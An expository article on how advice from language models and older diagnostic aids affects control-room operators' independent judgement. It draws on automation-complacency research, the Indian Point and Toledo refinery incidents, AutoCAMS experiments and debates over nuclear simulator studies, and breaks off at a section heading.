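# Keeping language-model advice from eroding operator independence in control rooms

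## What control-room operators do and how advice can weaken their judgement

A small crew runs a refinery, chemical plant, nuclear power station or electricity grid from a control room. They rarely touch the equipment, but they monitor pressures, temperatures, levels and flows on screens and panels, change settings, and send colleagues into the plant to open a valve or read a gauge. In the last few years, some plants and laboratories have begun giving these crews a *language model*, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. Operators can ask it what is wrong with a pump or what to do next.

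An *advisory system* is software that can suggest a diagnosis, a forecast or an action but cannot act on the plant, so the operator still decides. The operator therefore needs to notice when the advice is wrong, and constant advice may weaken that ability. *Operator independence* is the operator's ability to judge the plant's state from plant evidence, and to act on that judgement, without relying on the advice. Few studies have measured how language-model advice affects it in working operators. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, from students in laboratories, and from accidents that did not involve AI.

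### Automatic control, automatic shutdown and the operator in between

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) divides the control of a plant into layers. Bye works at the Halden project, an international research programme on control rooms in Norway. The innermost layer consists of simple automatic controllers. For example, a controller compares the measured level in a tank with a target and opens or closes a valve slightly. The next layer is a separate safety system that shuts the plant down when something goes badly wrong. The operator is the third layer. Bye uses the term *control loop* for all the functions, including human ones, that directly influence the plant's state in real time.

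Operators do most of their hard work in *abnormal situations*, which are plant states outside normal operation that automatic control does not correct and that have not yet triggered an automatic shutdown. They rely on alarms, which sound when a measurement crosses a preset limit, and written procedures, which give the steps for events that engineers foresaw. *Procedure adherence* means entering the right procedure, carrying it out, and noticing when it no longer fits the plant. Nuclear crews, who need a licence, practise all this on a *full-scope simulator*, a replica of their control room driven by a model of the whole plant.

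An advisory system would be alongside the operator in the third layer. Bye's examples include software that filters alarms during a disturbance and software that helps the crew diagnose the plant's state. Language models already do much work outside the control loop, such as searching old event reports for engineers who have time to think over the results. If a company connects that search to live advice in the control room, Bye argues, it belongs inside the loop and regulators should treat it as such.

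### One upset, from first alarm to cold shutdown

Indian Point Unit 2, a nuclear reactor north of New York City, was running at 99 percent power on the evening of 15 February 2000. In this type of reactor, hot water from the core flows through thin metal tubes inside a steam generator and boils the separate water around them, making steam that drives the turbine. A cracked tube lets radioactive water into the steam. Staff had been tracking a tiny leak of this kind for weeks, and by then it was three or four gallons a day.

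*Manual Reactor Trip Following Steam Generator Tube Failure* (2001), by the plant's owner, Consolidated Edison, gives the sequence of events almost minute by minute. At 19:17 two radiation monitors alarmed, one of them dedicated to steam generator 24, and a third showed a rising trend. Two minutes later the water level began to fall in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's water circuit at pressure. The readings pointed to a substantial leak in steam generator 24. The diagnosis was strong because the instruments measured different things, and a faulty radiation monitor would not have made the water level fall.

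The crew opened the procedure for a tube leak and started a second pump to put water back into the circuit. At 19:29 they shut the reactor down by hand and moved to the emergency procedure for a reactor trip. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Preliminary Precursor Analysis*, the leak had jumped from 4 gallons a day to more than 75 gallons a minute, and the crew shut the reactor down 13 minutes later.

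By 20:34 the crew had closed off the damaged steam generator and the plant was stable. At 21:02, valves that dump steam to the condenser opened, and the reactor cooled faster than the crew expected. The pressurizer level fell again. The crew started emergency water injection by hand, returned to the reactor-trip procedure, and then moved to the procedure for a ruptured tube. In just under two hours they had used four procedures, one of them twice.

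The next morning two procedures conflicted. The recovery procedure required pressure below 300 psi before the crew could switch to the final cooling system. Another required them to stop the main coolant pumps, their normal means of controlling pressure, if pressure fell below 350 psi. The crew and their managers halted the cooldown until they received an approved procedure change at 09:19. The plant reached cold shutdown that afternoon, and monitoring outside the site detected no rise in radiation.

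The stages in this case are common to most upsets. Operators detect that something has changed, work out the cause, choose a procedure, act, and watch whether the plant responds as they expected. If it does not, they start again. A machine can take over any of these stages. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) summarises a widely used scheme that divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The *degree of automation* is how much of that work the machine does. Alarms do part of the information gathering. Advisory systems also help with analysing information and choosing an action, which called for the most judgement during the Indian Point evening. According to slides on NASA's website, a higher degree of automation brings larger benefits when the automation works and larger problems when it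 fails.

### Situation awareness, complacency and bias

The slides link those larger problems to a loss of *situation awareness*. The engineer Mica Endsley defines this as having three levels: perceiving the plant's state, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. At Indian Point, these meant seeing the radiation alarms and the falling level, recognising a leak in one particular steam generator, and foreseeing that the pumps would not keep up.

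Operators can have the first level without the second. On 20 September 2022, at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, a board operator (the person at the control-room console) opened a valve to relieve an overfull vessel. The valve sent naphtha, a flammable petroleum liquid, into a tower that was running on vapour only. The tower overflowed into a drum that normally held fuel gas. The board operator saw the drum's level alarm and told colleagues outside to drain it as fast as they could. Two of them released the contents to the ground, and the vapour caught fire and killed them. Everyone involved knew that the level was high, but the source of the liquid was much harder to see, and liquid found in that drum before had typically been a water-based solution that does not burn.

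The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes a control room where one board operator normally covered six areas of the refinery, though a second had come in to help on the night of the fire. The console received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 52 every ten minutes, against a common limit of ten. It received 281 in the worst ten minutes, according to the professional association AIHA (2024). The refinery had no procedure for a high liquid level in the drum. The investigators concluded that with fewer alarms, the board operators might have traced the overflow to its source.

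This is a fair example of why companies want advisory systems. An aid that compared the flow into the tower with the flow out of it might have supplied the missing second level reading. But the CSB also blamed the refinery for relying too heavily on human intervention, and better advice would not have reduced that reliance.

One risk of advice is *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated aid less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Definitions vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three common elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. The third element means complacency can be identified only after something has gone wrong, so some researchers prefer to compare how often people check with how often they ideally should.

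The word "complacency" misleadingly suggests laziness. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Merritt and colleagues add that turning to the manual tasks may be a rational choice if the aid is very reliable. An operator with several upsets in progress and an aid that is nearly always right has good reason to look elsewhere, but this causes trouble when the aid is wrong.

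*Automation bias* is the related habit of letting an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. It can lead to *omission errors*, where people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and *commission errors*, where they follow wrong advice. Suppose Indian Point had had an advisory system that watched for tube leaks. The crew would have made an omission error if they had overlooked the rising radiation because the system showed nothing, and a commission error if they had closed off the wrong steam generator because the system named it. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. Their evidence comes from aids that predate language models.

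### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument about what automation does to operators. It describes designers who think people are unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These are an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs, and the most important is taking over when the automatic system fails.

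Operators who take over from an automatic system need skills they no longer practise. When experienced operators change a setting, they make few moves and the process settles smoothly at the new value. Inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target, and experienced ones may start to do the same after a long period of only watching. Diagnosis suffers too, because people best recall knowledge they use often, and they acquire it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Operators also need to keep track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that on manually controlled plants they might arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for this. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation hasn't had that preparation and has to make decisions with minimal information.

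Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for operators to monitor the computer. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A company may also have installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator then cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

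Bainbridge also wrote that operators who follow advice have slower and less integrated reactions than those who generate the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". In one study Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Procedures raise a similar difficulty because they cannot cover every event. A company trains people to follow instructions and then depends on them to fill the gaps, as the Indian Point crew did on the morning after the tube failed.

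*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies. Most of it concerns machines that act, so it needs adjustment before it can be applied to systems that advise. An operator who receives advice still moves the valves, and so should keep their manual skill and some of their ongoing sense of the plant's state. Diagnosis is the skill most at risk because the advice takes it over, but how much of it operators lose over the years would need to be measured.

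Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, giving operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to stay active. Bainbridge had considered a similar idea, artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, but rejected it because they would stop trusting the system. Bainbridge's position seems stronger for a live plant, where operators could act on the deliberately bad advice.

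### How language-model advice differs from an alarm or a rule-based aid

An alarm sounds when a measured value crosses a set limit. A false alarm usually comes from a problem with the sensor or the limit, and an operator can check both. A rule-based aid applies rules that an engineer wrote, for example that two radiation alarms and a falling pressurizer level suggest a tube leak. It gives the same output for the same readings, and no output when no rule applies.

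Operators can ask a language model anything. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes operators who ask about the plant's current status through a chat window instead of collecting the sensor readings themselves, and calls this a fundamental shift in how operators work. This saves time, but operators who collect the readings also come across things that nobody thought to ask about. An accurate answer about one pump may not mention a level that is falling elsewhere, which creates a new way to make omission errors.

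The model also gives well-written reasons for its answers. An operator may feel that reading them is a way of checking the advice, but the model generates them in the same way as the diagnosis, and it can make a coherent case for a wrong one. Bye does not expect anyone to explain to users how such systems work internally, but thinks it might be possible to give the grounds for a conclusion. The useful grounds for an operator are those that name an instrument reading, because the operator can check it.

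Language models' answers also vary. Bye notes that engineers can, to some extent, validate that ordinary machine-learning software gives the same output for the same input, whereas language models can invent things. Rewording a question may change the answer, so a successful test on one set of questions gives weaker assurance about the next. Wrong answers have the same tone and amount of detail as right ones. Yamani and colleagues point out that operators who don't recognise an error may draw false conclusions about the plant. Operators who do recognise it may trust the system less from then on, including when it is right.

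Both papers separate trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Operators can trust a system more or less than it deserves. One partial remedy is good *calibration*, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, because operators could then check the least certain answers first. Neither paper reports a test with operators. Yamani and colleagues reviewed 41 earlier papers, and Bye's paper is conceptual.

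Bye also warns that AI engineers may speak of answers being correct 94 percent of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. This gap is a good reason not to rely on a language model for a safety function, but a weaker reason to refuse its advice. Unaided operators do not achieve one in a million either, and the automatic shutdown system backs them up with or without the model's advice.

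### Operator independence in numbers

Suppose the operators at Indian Point had an advisory system, and it wrongly named steam generator 23 as the one to close off. One operator compares the radiation monitors for the separate steam generators, sees that the high reading belongs to 24, and closes off 24. This operator has practised *verification*, which means checking advice against instruments or other evidence before acting on it. Another operator follows the advice without checking and closes off 23. If the advice had been right, both would have closed off the same generator, and an observer could not have told which of them was independent.

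A second hypothetical example, with invented figures, shows how much this can matter. An aid is wrong in 2 percent of cases. An operator who checks its advice misses 10 percent of its errors, and an operator with no aid misdiagnoses 10 percent of cases. If *e* is the aid's error rate, *c* the share of advice that the operator checks and *m* the share of errors that a check misses, then the share of cases that end in a wrong action is

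*e* × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*].

With half the advice checked, this gives 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.011, or 1.1 percent.

| Situation | Errors that a check misses | Cases ending in a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks all advice | 10% | 0.2% |
| Operator checks half the advice | 10% | 1.1% |
| Operator checks all advice, but poorly | 50% | 1.0% |
| Operator checks nothing | – | 2.0% |
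| Operator works without the aid | – | 10% |

Dropping from full checking to half makes the result more than five times worse, though it is still about nine times better than having no aid. A manager who wants the system and a safety engineer who fears it can therefore both be reasonable, since the manager is comparing the 1.1 percent with the row for no aid and the engineer is comparing it with the row for full checking. The third row shows that how often operators check is only part of the matter. An operator who checks everything but no longer knows what a contradictory reading would look like does about as badly as one who skips every second check.

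The figures depend on assumptions that a real plant may not meet, such as the aid's error rate staying at 2 percent. If operators check half the advice, the aid stops being better than the unaided operator once it is wrong in about 18 percent of cases. An aid with a low average error rate could exceed that level in rare upsets, although operators would probably do worse in those too.

The formula also treats the choice of what to check as random, but operators with a good sense for suspicious advice will do better. If the half they check contains 80 percent of the errors, wrong actions fall from 1.1 percent to about 0.6 percent. The fluency of language models is particularly harmful here because it removes the oddities that would have helped an operator recognize which answers to doubt.

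This also assumes that the operator checks the aid against separate evidence. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the operator will miss far more than 10 percent of the errors.

Finally, the operator's own 10 percent may not stay constant. If years of advice raised it to 20 percent, the plant's results might look excellent while the aid was running and correct. The difference would appear when the aid was down, or in the share of the aid's errors that operators caught.

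## Experiments on whether reliable advice stops people checking

In a working control room, it is hard to tell whether an operator has checked a piece of advice. An observer may see the operator glance at a panel but cannot know which number they read or whether they took it in. Psychologists in Berlin used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a small plant that hides every reading until the participant clicks on it, so each check is recorded. Their participants were engineering students, and the advice came from a simple diagnostic aid, not a language model.

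### A plant that records every check

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a part fails, for example when a valve leaks or a sensor gives false readings. A master alarm then comes on. The participant has to find the cause and send the matching repair order, and must control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds that the repair takes. To divide their attention, participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

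Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, put 56 students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid, and the other three had aids with different degrees of automation. All the students first spent a session learning to diagnose every fault by hand. The researchers told the students with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

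The experiment itself had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand, without the aid, in the first and last blocks. During the middle three, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the nineteenth and last.

To score checking, the researchers worked out beforehand which steps were needed to confirm or rule out each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings and harder ones three or four. For the hardest, the readings fitted two possible causes, so participants also had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded. A participant's score was the share of the necessary steps they took between the alarm and the first repair order.

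Each reading disappeared again after ten seconds, so checking took more work than looking at a panel that is always lit. Operators in a real control room might therefore check more than these students did. They also have far more to look at than five subsystems.

### What the students checked and what they missed

While the aid was right, the three groups that used it diagnosed about 100 percent of faults correctly, up from between 81 and 86 percent by hand before they received it. The group without an aid averaged 91 percent over the same blocks.

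They also kept checking. On average they took 93.5 percent of the necessary steps, and this share did not fall over the three blocks. The readings they dropped were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues see this as learning to check efficiently. That seems right, although an operator who looks only at the readings needed to check the diagnosis will come across fewer unrelated problems.

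Participants did check less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They took 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the hardest. Most of the shortfall came from the group whose aid carried out the repair actions itself. These participants read the instruments but tended to skip the interventions that would have distinguished between the two possible causes. They also sent the correct repair order after an average of 21 seconds, compared with 28 seconds in the other two aided groups, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis.

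Then came the wrong diagnosis.

| What the aid did | Participants who got the critical fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Named the fault | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Named the fault and listed the actions to take | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out on approval | 5 of 14 (36%) |

All three aids did serious harm on this fault. The differences between them were one or two people, too few to show which design is safer.

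The aid still reduced errors overall, with participants getting about 2 percent of the 19 faults wrong with an aid and about 9 percent wrong without one. If people always followed 43 percent of wrong diagnoses, the aid would have to be wrong in about one case in five before they made more errors with it than without it. That is close to the break-even point in the invented example earlier. But a second experiment showed that people change their behavior after an aid has been wrong.

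### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 participants who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened every reading they needed to check it. The other 11 had, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Even if all 24 participants who rejected the diagnosis had also made a complete check, 11 of the 35 complete checks, or 31 percent, would have failed to prevent the error.

While the aid was right, people who would later catch its error spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, the people who caught the error slowed down sharply. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace, a pattern Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

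Their second experiment tested this directly with 88 new students. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and a questionnaire asked what they had checked and what it had shown. Eleven people accepted the diagnosis, six of them after checking incompletely. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar gaps in their recall.

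Poor understanding of the plant is an unlikely cause. Only students who had passed a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding took part, according to Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment. Inattention may not be the only cause. Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. They may have barely looked, or they may have looked and seen what the aid had led them to expect, and a questionnaire cannot show which.

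Airline pilots make this lapse as well as students. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator showing the autopilot's mode and still misjudged it. Moving the display does not seem to prevent the lapse. Merritt and colleagues describe two failed attempts to reduce complacency by placing the automated task in the centre of the screen.

How often a complete check fails is much less certain. The minimum was 31 percent in the first experiment but only 6 percent (five out of 82) in the second. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the students in the second experiment had an extra day of practice and half of them had already seen the aid fail. At either rate, a plant that recorded which screens its operators opened after receiving advice would overestimate how much they verified it.

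### Seeing the aid fail

All 88 students used the aid that carried out repairs on approval. For half of them, its first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final, wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, having seen the aid fail at the start | Followed it, having never seen the aid fail |
|---|---|---|
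| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Total | 2 of 44 (5%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |

A single early failure cut the errors by about three quarters. The numbers are small enough that a few people either way would change the ratio a good deal, but the difference is statistically significant. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, so the experiment gives no evidence that 20 correct answers make people more careless than five do. It does not show what effect several thousand would have.

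Among the students who worked for the full two hours, those who had seen the aid fail took 97.4 percent of the necessary steps, compared with 92.0 percent for those who had not. The students who had seen the failure reported less trust in the aid afterward, and their trust recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct advice, but their checking stayed high throughout. A survey of operators' trust could therefore mislead a manager about how much they check.

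The Berlin group had already tried this as training. In an experiment with 24 participants, those who experienced failures of the aid during training checked significantly more thoroughly afterwards than those who had only heard that failures were possible. About a fifth of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested whether what people learn from one kind of failure carries over to another. They trained 24 students, one of whom they later excluded for ignoring instructions. In training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and reported all ten for the rest. They warned both groups that the aid could fail. In the test, the aid missed two faults and, at the end, misdiagnosed one.

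The training worked well against omission errors. When the aid first missed a fault, 80 percent of the students without the experience overlooked it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had it. The trained students had been opening about 19 readings a minute while the aid reported nothing wrong, and the others about 14. By the aid's second miss the gap had almost closed, because the untrained students had by then experienced a miss themselves.

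The same training did not help participants resist wrong diagnoses. Seventy-four percent followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost equal numbers in the two groups. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite pattern from earlier work, in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the plant more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust a specific function of an aid while still trusting the others.

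This is sensible behaviour, but it makes training harder to design. A language model can overlook a problem, misdiagnose it, invent a procedure step or misquote a reading. If the pattern holds, operators would need to experience each of these errors in a simulator. A simulator is also a safe place to give operators the deliberately bad advice that Bye suggested.

The abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, stating that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The Berlin results fit this if "prevent" means eliminate. Warnings alone did little, since every participant in these experiments had received one. Seeing the aid fail helped far more, but it did not eliminate all errors and helped only against the kind of failure participants had seen. None of these experiments followed participants for more than a few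 hours after the failure, so they don't show how often a plant should repeat the training.

Another experiment by the Berlin group suggests that lapses in checking are not a fixed human limit. Thirty-two students used AutoCAMS once by day and once in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis in each student's second session. Seven of the 16 students who received it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. Students took 97 percent of the necessary checking steps at night and 92 percent by day, but responded more slowly in a side task at night. The researchers suggest that the sleepy students knew they were impaired and compensated. Incomplete checking explained the errors better here than in earlier experiments. The rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had taken only 62 percent of the necessary steps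 for that fault, while those who rejected it had taken all of them.

### When the aid disappears

In the 56-student experiment, Manzey and colleagues removed the aid for the last block. The participants diagnosed faults as accurately as at the start, and faster. Two hours of advice had not harmed their ability to diagnose, perhaps because they had kept checking the aid's diagnoses against the readings.

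The results for manual control were different. While the system waited for its repair, participants had to keep the oxygen level within limits. Those whose aid had left this job to them got better at it between the first block and the last, while those whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse. The effect was weak, but Manzey and colleagues warn that a few hours in a laboratory may understate what happens over months or years.

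The result fits the trade-off mentioned earlier between larger benefits when automation works and larger problems when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They base it on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

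Few of those experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, treating performance as tied where a difference was not significant. It correlated the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions in pairs. Tau is +1 if the more automated condition scored higher in every pair, −1 if it scored lower in every pair, and 0 if there was no pattern. In the last block of the 56-student experiment, for example, two aids tied and the most automated one did worse than both. With a correction for the tie, tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82.

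| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The costs are real on average but vary between experiments. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that performance was worse with more automation. Manzey and colleagues describe one of the exceptions, in which the most automated aid acted on its own unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time. Its users checked more and coped better when it failed, perhaps because the waiting period gave them time to check and nothing else to do about the fault.

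The meta-analysis also reports that the trade-off becomes much sharper when automation moves from analysing the situation to selecting the action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown reached −0.90. As a simple rule, designers could let the machine diagnose and leave the choice of action to the operator.

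The evidence for the rule is weaker than the −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both used AutoCAMS. One of these, the 56-student experiment, found that later manual performance suffered when the aid carried out the actions, but not when it only listed them. The other, the sleep experiment, compared an aid that only diagnosed with one that did everything. Neither experiment can show that the trouble starts when a machine selects the action, and both are consistent with it starting when the machine carries the action out. An advisory system, by definition, does not carry out actions.

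Another difficulty in applying these figures to advice is that a breakdown, in the meta-analysis, means the aid stops and the person has to do its job. Language models will sometimes be unavailable, but it is more troubling when they keep running and give a wrong answer. The meta-analysis counted errors of that kind under situation awareness, where the average correlation is weaker.

Separate evidence on wrong advice gives the rule some support. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when an aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The aid that recommended an action did more harm. A study of military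 command decisions found a similar pattern. The AutoCAMS students, by contrast, followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether or not the aid also recommended actions. It is reasonable to suspect that in process plants a recommended action is riskier than a diagnosis alone, but nobody has shown this.

### The dispute over nuclear operators

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. The professionals in the other four came from aviation, and none was a plant operator. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied automation with nuclear crews, regard this as a fundamental weakness. In a response to another researcher, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one cannot predict performance in the other. Their doubts grew out of experience in realistic simulators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, their 2018 slides,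 lists a series of automation studies that began in 1997, most of them at the Halden project's laboratory.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope nuclear simulator. As Wickens and colleagues describe the experiment, crews used a computerised procedure system to test a pressure relief system, working either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, the researchers measured how the crews dealt with it. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the failure, and it improved their situation awareness on the study's own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer the designers of complex systems.

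Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. Their best argument is that the valve broke but the procedure system kept working correctly, and a working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the aid stops working or gives wrong advice. They are right about that, so the experiment gives no reason to worry less about wrong advice.

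However, it does bear on another worry, that crews who have handed routine steps to a machine might be slow to notice when plant equipment breaks. Plant equipment breaks more often than a good aid does. At Indian Point, the steam generator tube failed while every automatic system was working properly. If automation made crews inattentive to the plant in general, that inattention had a fair chance to show when the valve stuck.

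It is less clear whether the experiment could have detected such an effect. It had eight crews in each of its counterbalanced conditions, and Wickens and colleagues point out that this may be too few to reveal a difference in how crews handled the failure. They fault Jamieson and Skraaning for not reporting statistical power, the chance that a study of a given size would detect a real effect. This objection matters here because the main finding is that no difference appeared. It probably also applies to most studies in full-scope simulators, since licensed crews are scarce and expensive.

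They also criticise the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant measurements were at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The answers partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, which a few hours with more automation would hardly reduce. The reported improvement is therefore weak evidence that operators were following events more closely.

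In their own ratings, however, operators reported more problems of being out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning were too quick to dismiss this because measured performance had not changed. The ratings are worth taking seriously as a possible early sign of trouble, but they may only reflect that operators had less to do.

The remaining objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare gains with losses. This matters for a full test of the model, but it does little to defend the model's claim that automation causes losses, because Jamieson and Skraaning were mainly disputing that claim and did look for losses.

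Wickens and colleagues say the question remains open for real work settings. The meta-analysis, which drew mostly on experiments with students, shows that more automation left people worse prepared to take over, on average. Jamieson and Skraaning show that one group of professional crews coped with an equipment failure while their aid was working. Researchers would have to give such crews wrong advice and record what they checked to find out whether they would catch it.

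### Newer automation and language models

Recent work on nuclear control rooms still tends to favour more automation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task. High automation and "consensual operation", which resembles the AutoCAMS aid that acted once the participant approved, gave the best overall results. We would expect this for routine work, given the meta-analysis. Before choosing either scheme, a designer would also want to know how well operators perform under it when the automation is wrong.

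No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how often plant operators check a language model's advice during supervisory work. For now, estimates have to come from AutoCAMS and similar experiments, where the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from none to about three quarters, depending on the aid, the training and the group.

Some differences between AutoCAMS and a language model could help the operator. A model that makes a visible mistake every few days would keep giving operators the experience that made the students more careful. This would protect them only partly. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people working by hand. Competing work also matters. In another experiment they cite, the automation's reliability made no difference to how well people watched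 it when they had no other task. Operators may therefore check a language model's advice more carefully during a quiet shift than in the middle of an alarm flood.

The model's explanations could make operators either more or less likely to catch its errors. Merritt and colleagues report that people are particularly prone to complacency when a reliable aid doesn't explain what it does. The AutoCAMS aid gave only a diagnosis and, in some versions, a list of actions, so an aid that explains itself might cause less complacency. But some students looked at the numbers that contradicted the aid and still missed the conflict. A fluent paragraph explaining those numbers could have helped them notice it, if it quoted the readings correctly, or given them another reason not to look.

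## Computerised procedures and how crews follow them

The students in Berlin could check the aid's diagnosis only against the instruments. A nuclear crew can also check advice against approved written procedures, which engineers have reviewed in advance. Since the late 1980s, developers have been moving these procedures onto computers that read plant data and propose the next step. None of the early systems used a language model, but professional operators have tried them in simulators, and the results give some idea of how operators respond to guidance from software.

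### Why emergency procedures start from symptoms

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's water circuit, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened and then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed, because the light on their panel showed the electrical signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Water escaped for more than two hours. As the pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed water up into the pressurizer. The operators saw the high level there and concluded that the circuit was too full, so they cut back the emergency injection that would have kept the core covered, and about half the core melted.

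Before the Three Mile Island accident, emergency procedures were generally written for specific events. A crew had to identify the event and open the procedure for it, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. After the accident, the industry adopted *symptom-based procedures*. According to the NRC's *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (2000), a review by John O'Hara and colleagues, these let crews restore and maintain the plant's safety functions without first diagnosing the event.

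In practice the crew keep checking a few functions, including whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether water is cooling the core and whether something is carrying the heat away. If the steam generators have lost their water, the crew go to the procedure for restoring it, whatever the cause. There are still procedures for particular faults, such as the one for a ruptured tube that the Indian Point crew ended up following, but crews reach these by checking plant readings. A crew that never works out the fault can still keep the core cool.

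### What the software does at each step

A step may require pressurizer pressure above 1,830 psi. If the pressure is lower, the step calls for safety injection, in which emergency pumps force water into the reactor circuit. With a paper procedure, the supervisor reads the step aloud, a colleague at the panel finds the gauge and reads out the number, and the supervisor compares it with the limit. A computerised procedure reads the sensor and compares the reading with the limit. If the pressure is too low, it marks the condition as unmet and displays the instruction to start injection. Once the operator has responded, it records the result and moves to the next step.

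The software can also keep track of things that a crew using paper must remember. Some steps apply throughout a procedure, such as starting injection whenever the pressurizer level falls below 4 percent, and others are due after a set time. The software can monitor both, and it can keep the crew's place when they have several procedures open.

Designers can divide this work between operators and software in different ways. In an early version of the system for France's N4 reactors, operators judged each step themselves, and the software highlighted any answer that differed from its own. This protected operators' independence because they had to commit to their own answer. But they also became absorbed in single steps, and the NRC reports that they easily lost their overall view of the process.

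Such software can give a wrong result even if all its rules are correct. Some equipment has no sensor, so the software may count a component as available when the crew know it is not. A condition such as "pressure is decreasing" also requires judgement about how fast the pressure is falling and for how long. Still, the operator has a reviewed text on the screen and can look up the reading that decided the step.

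### When following the steps is not enough

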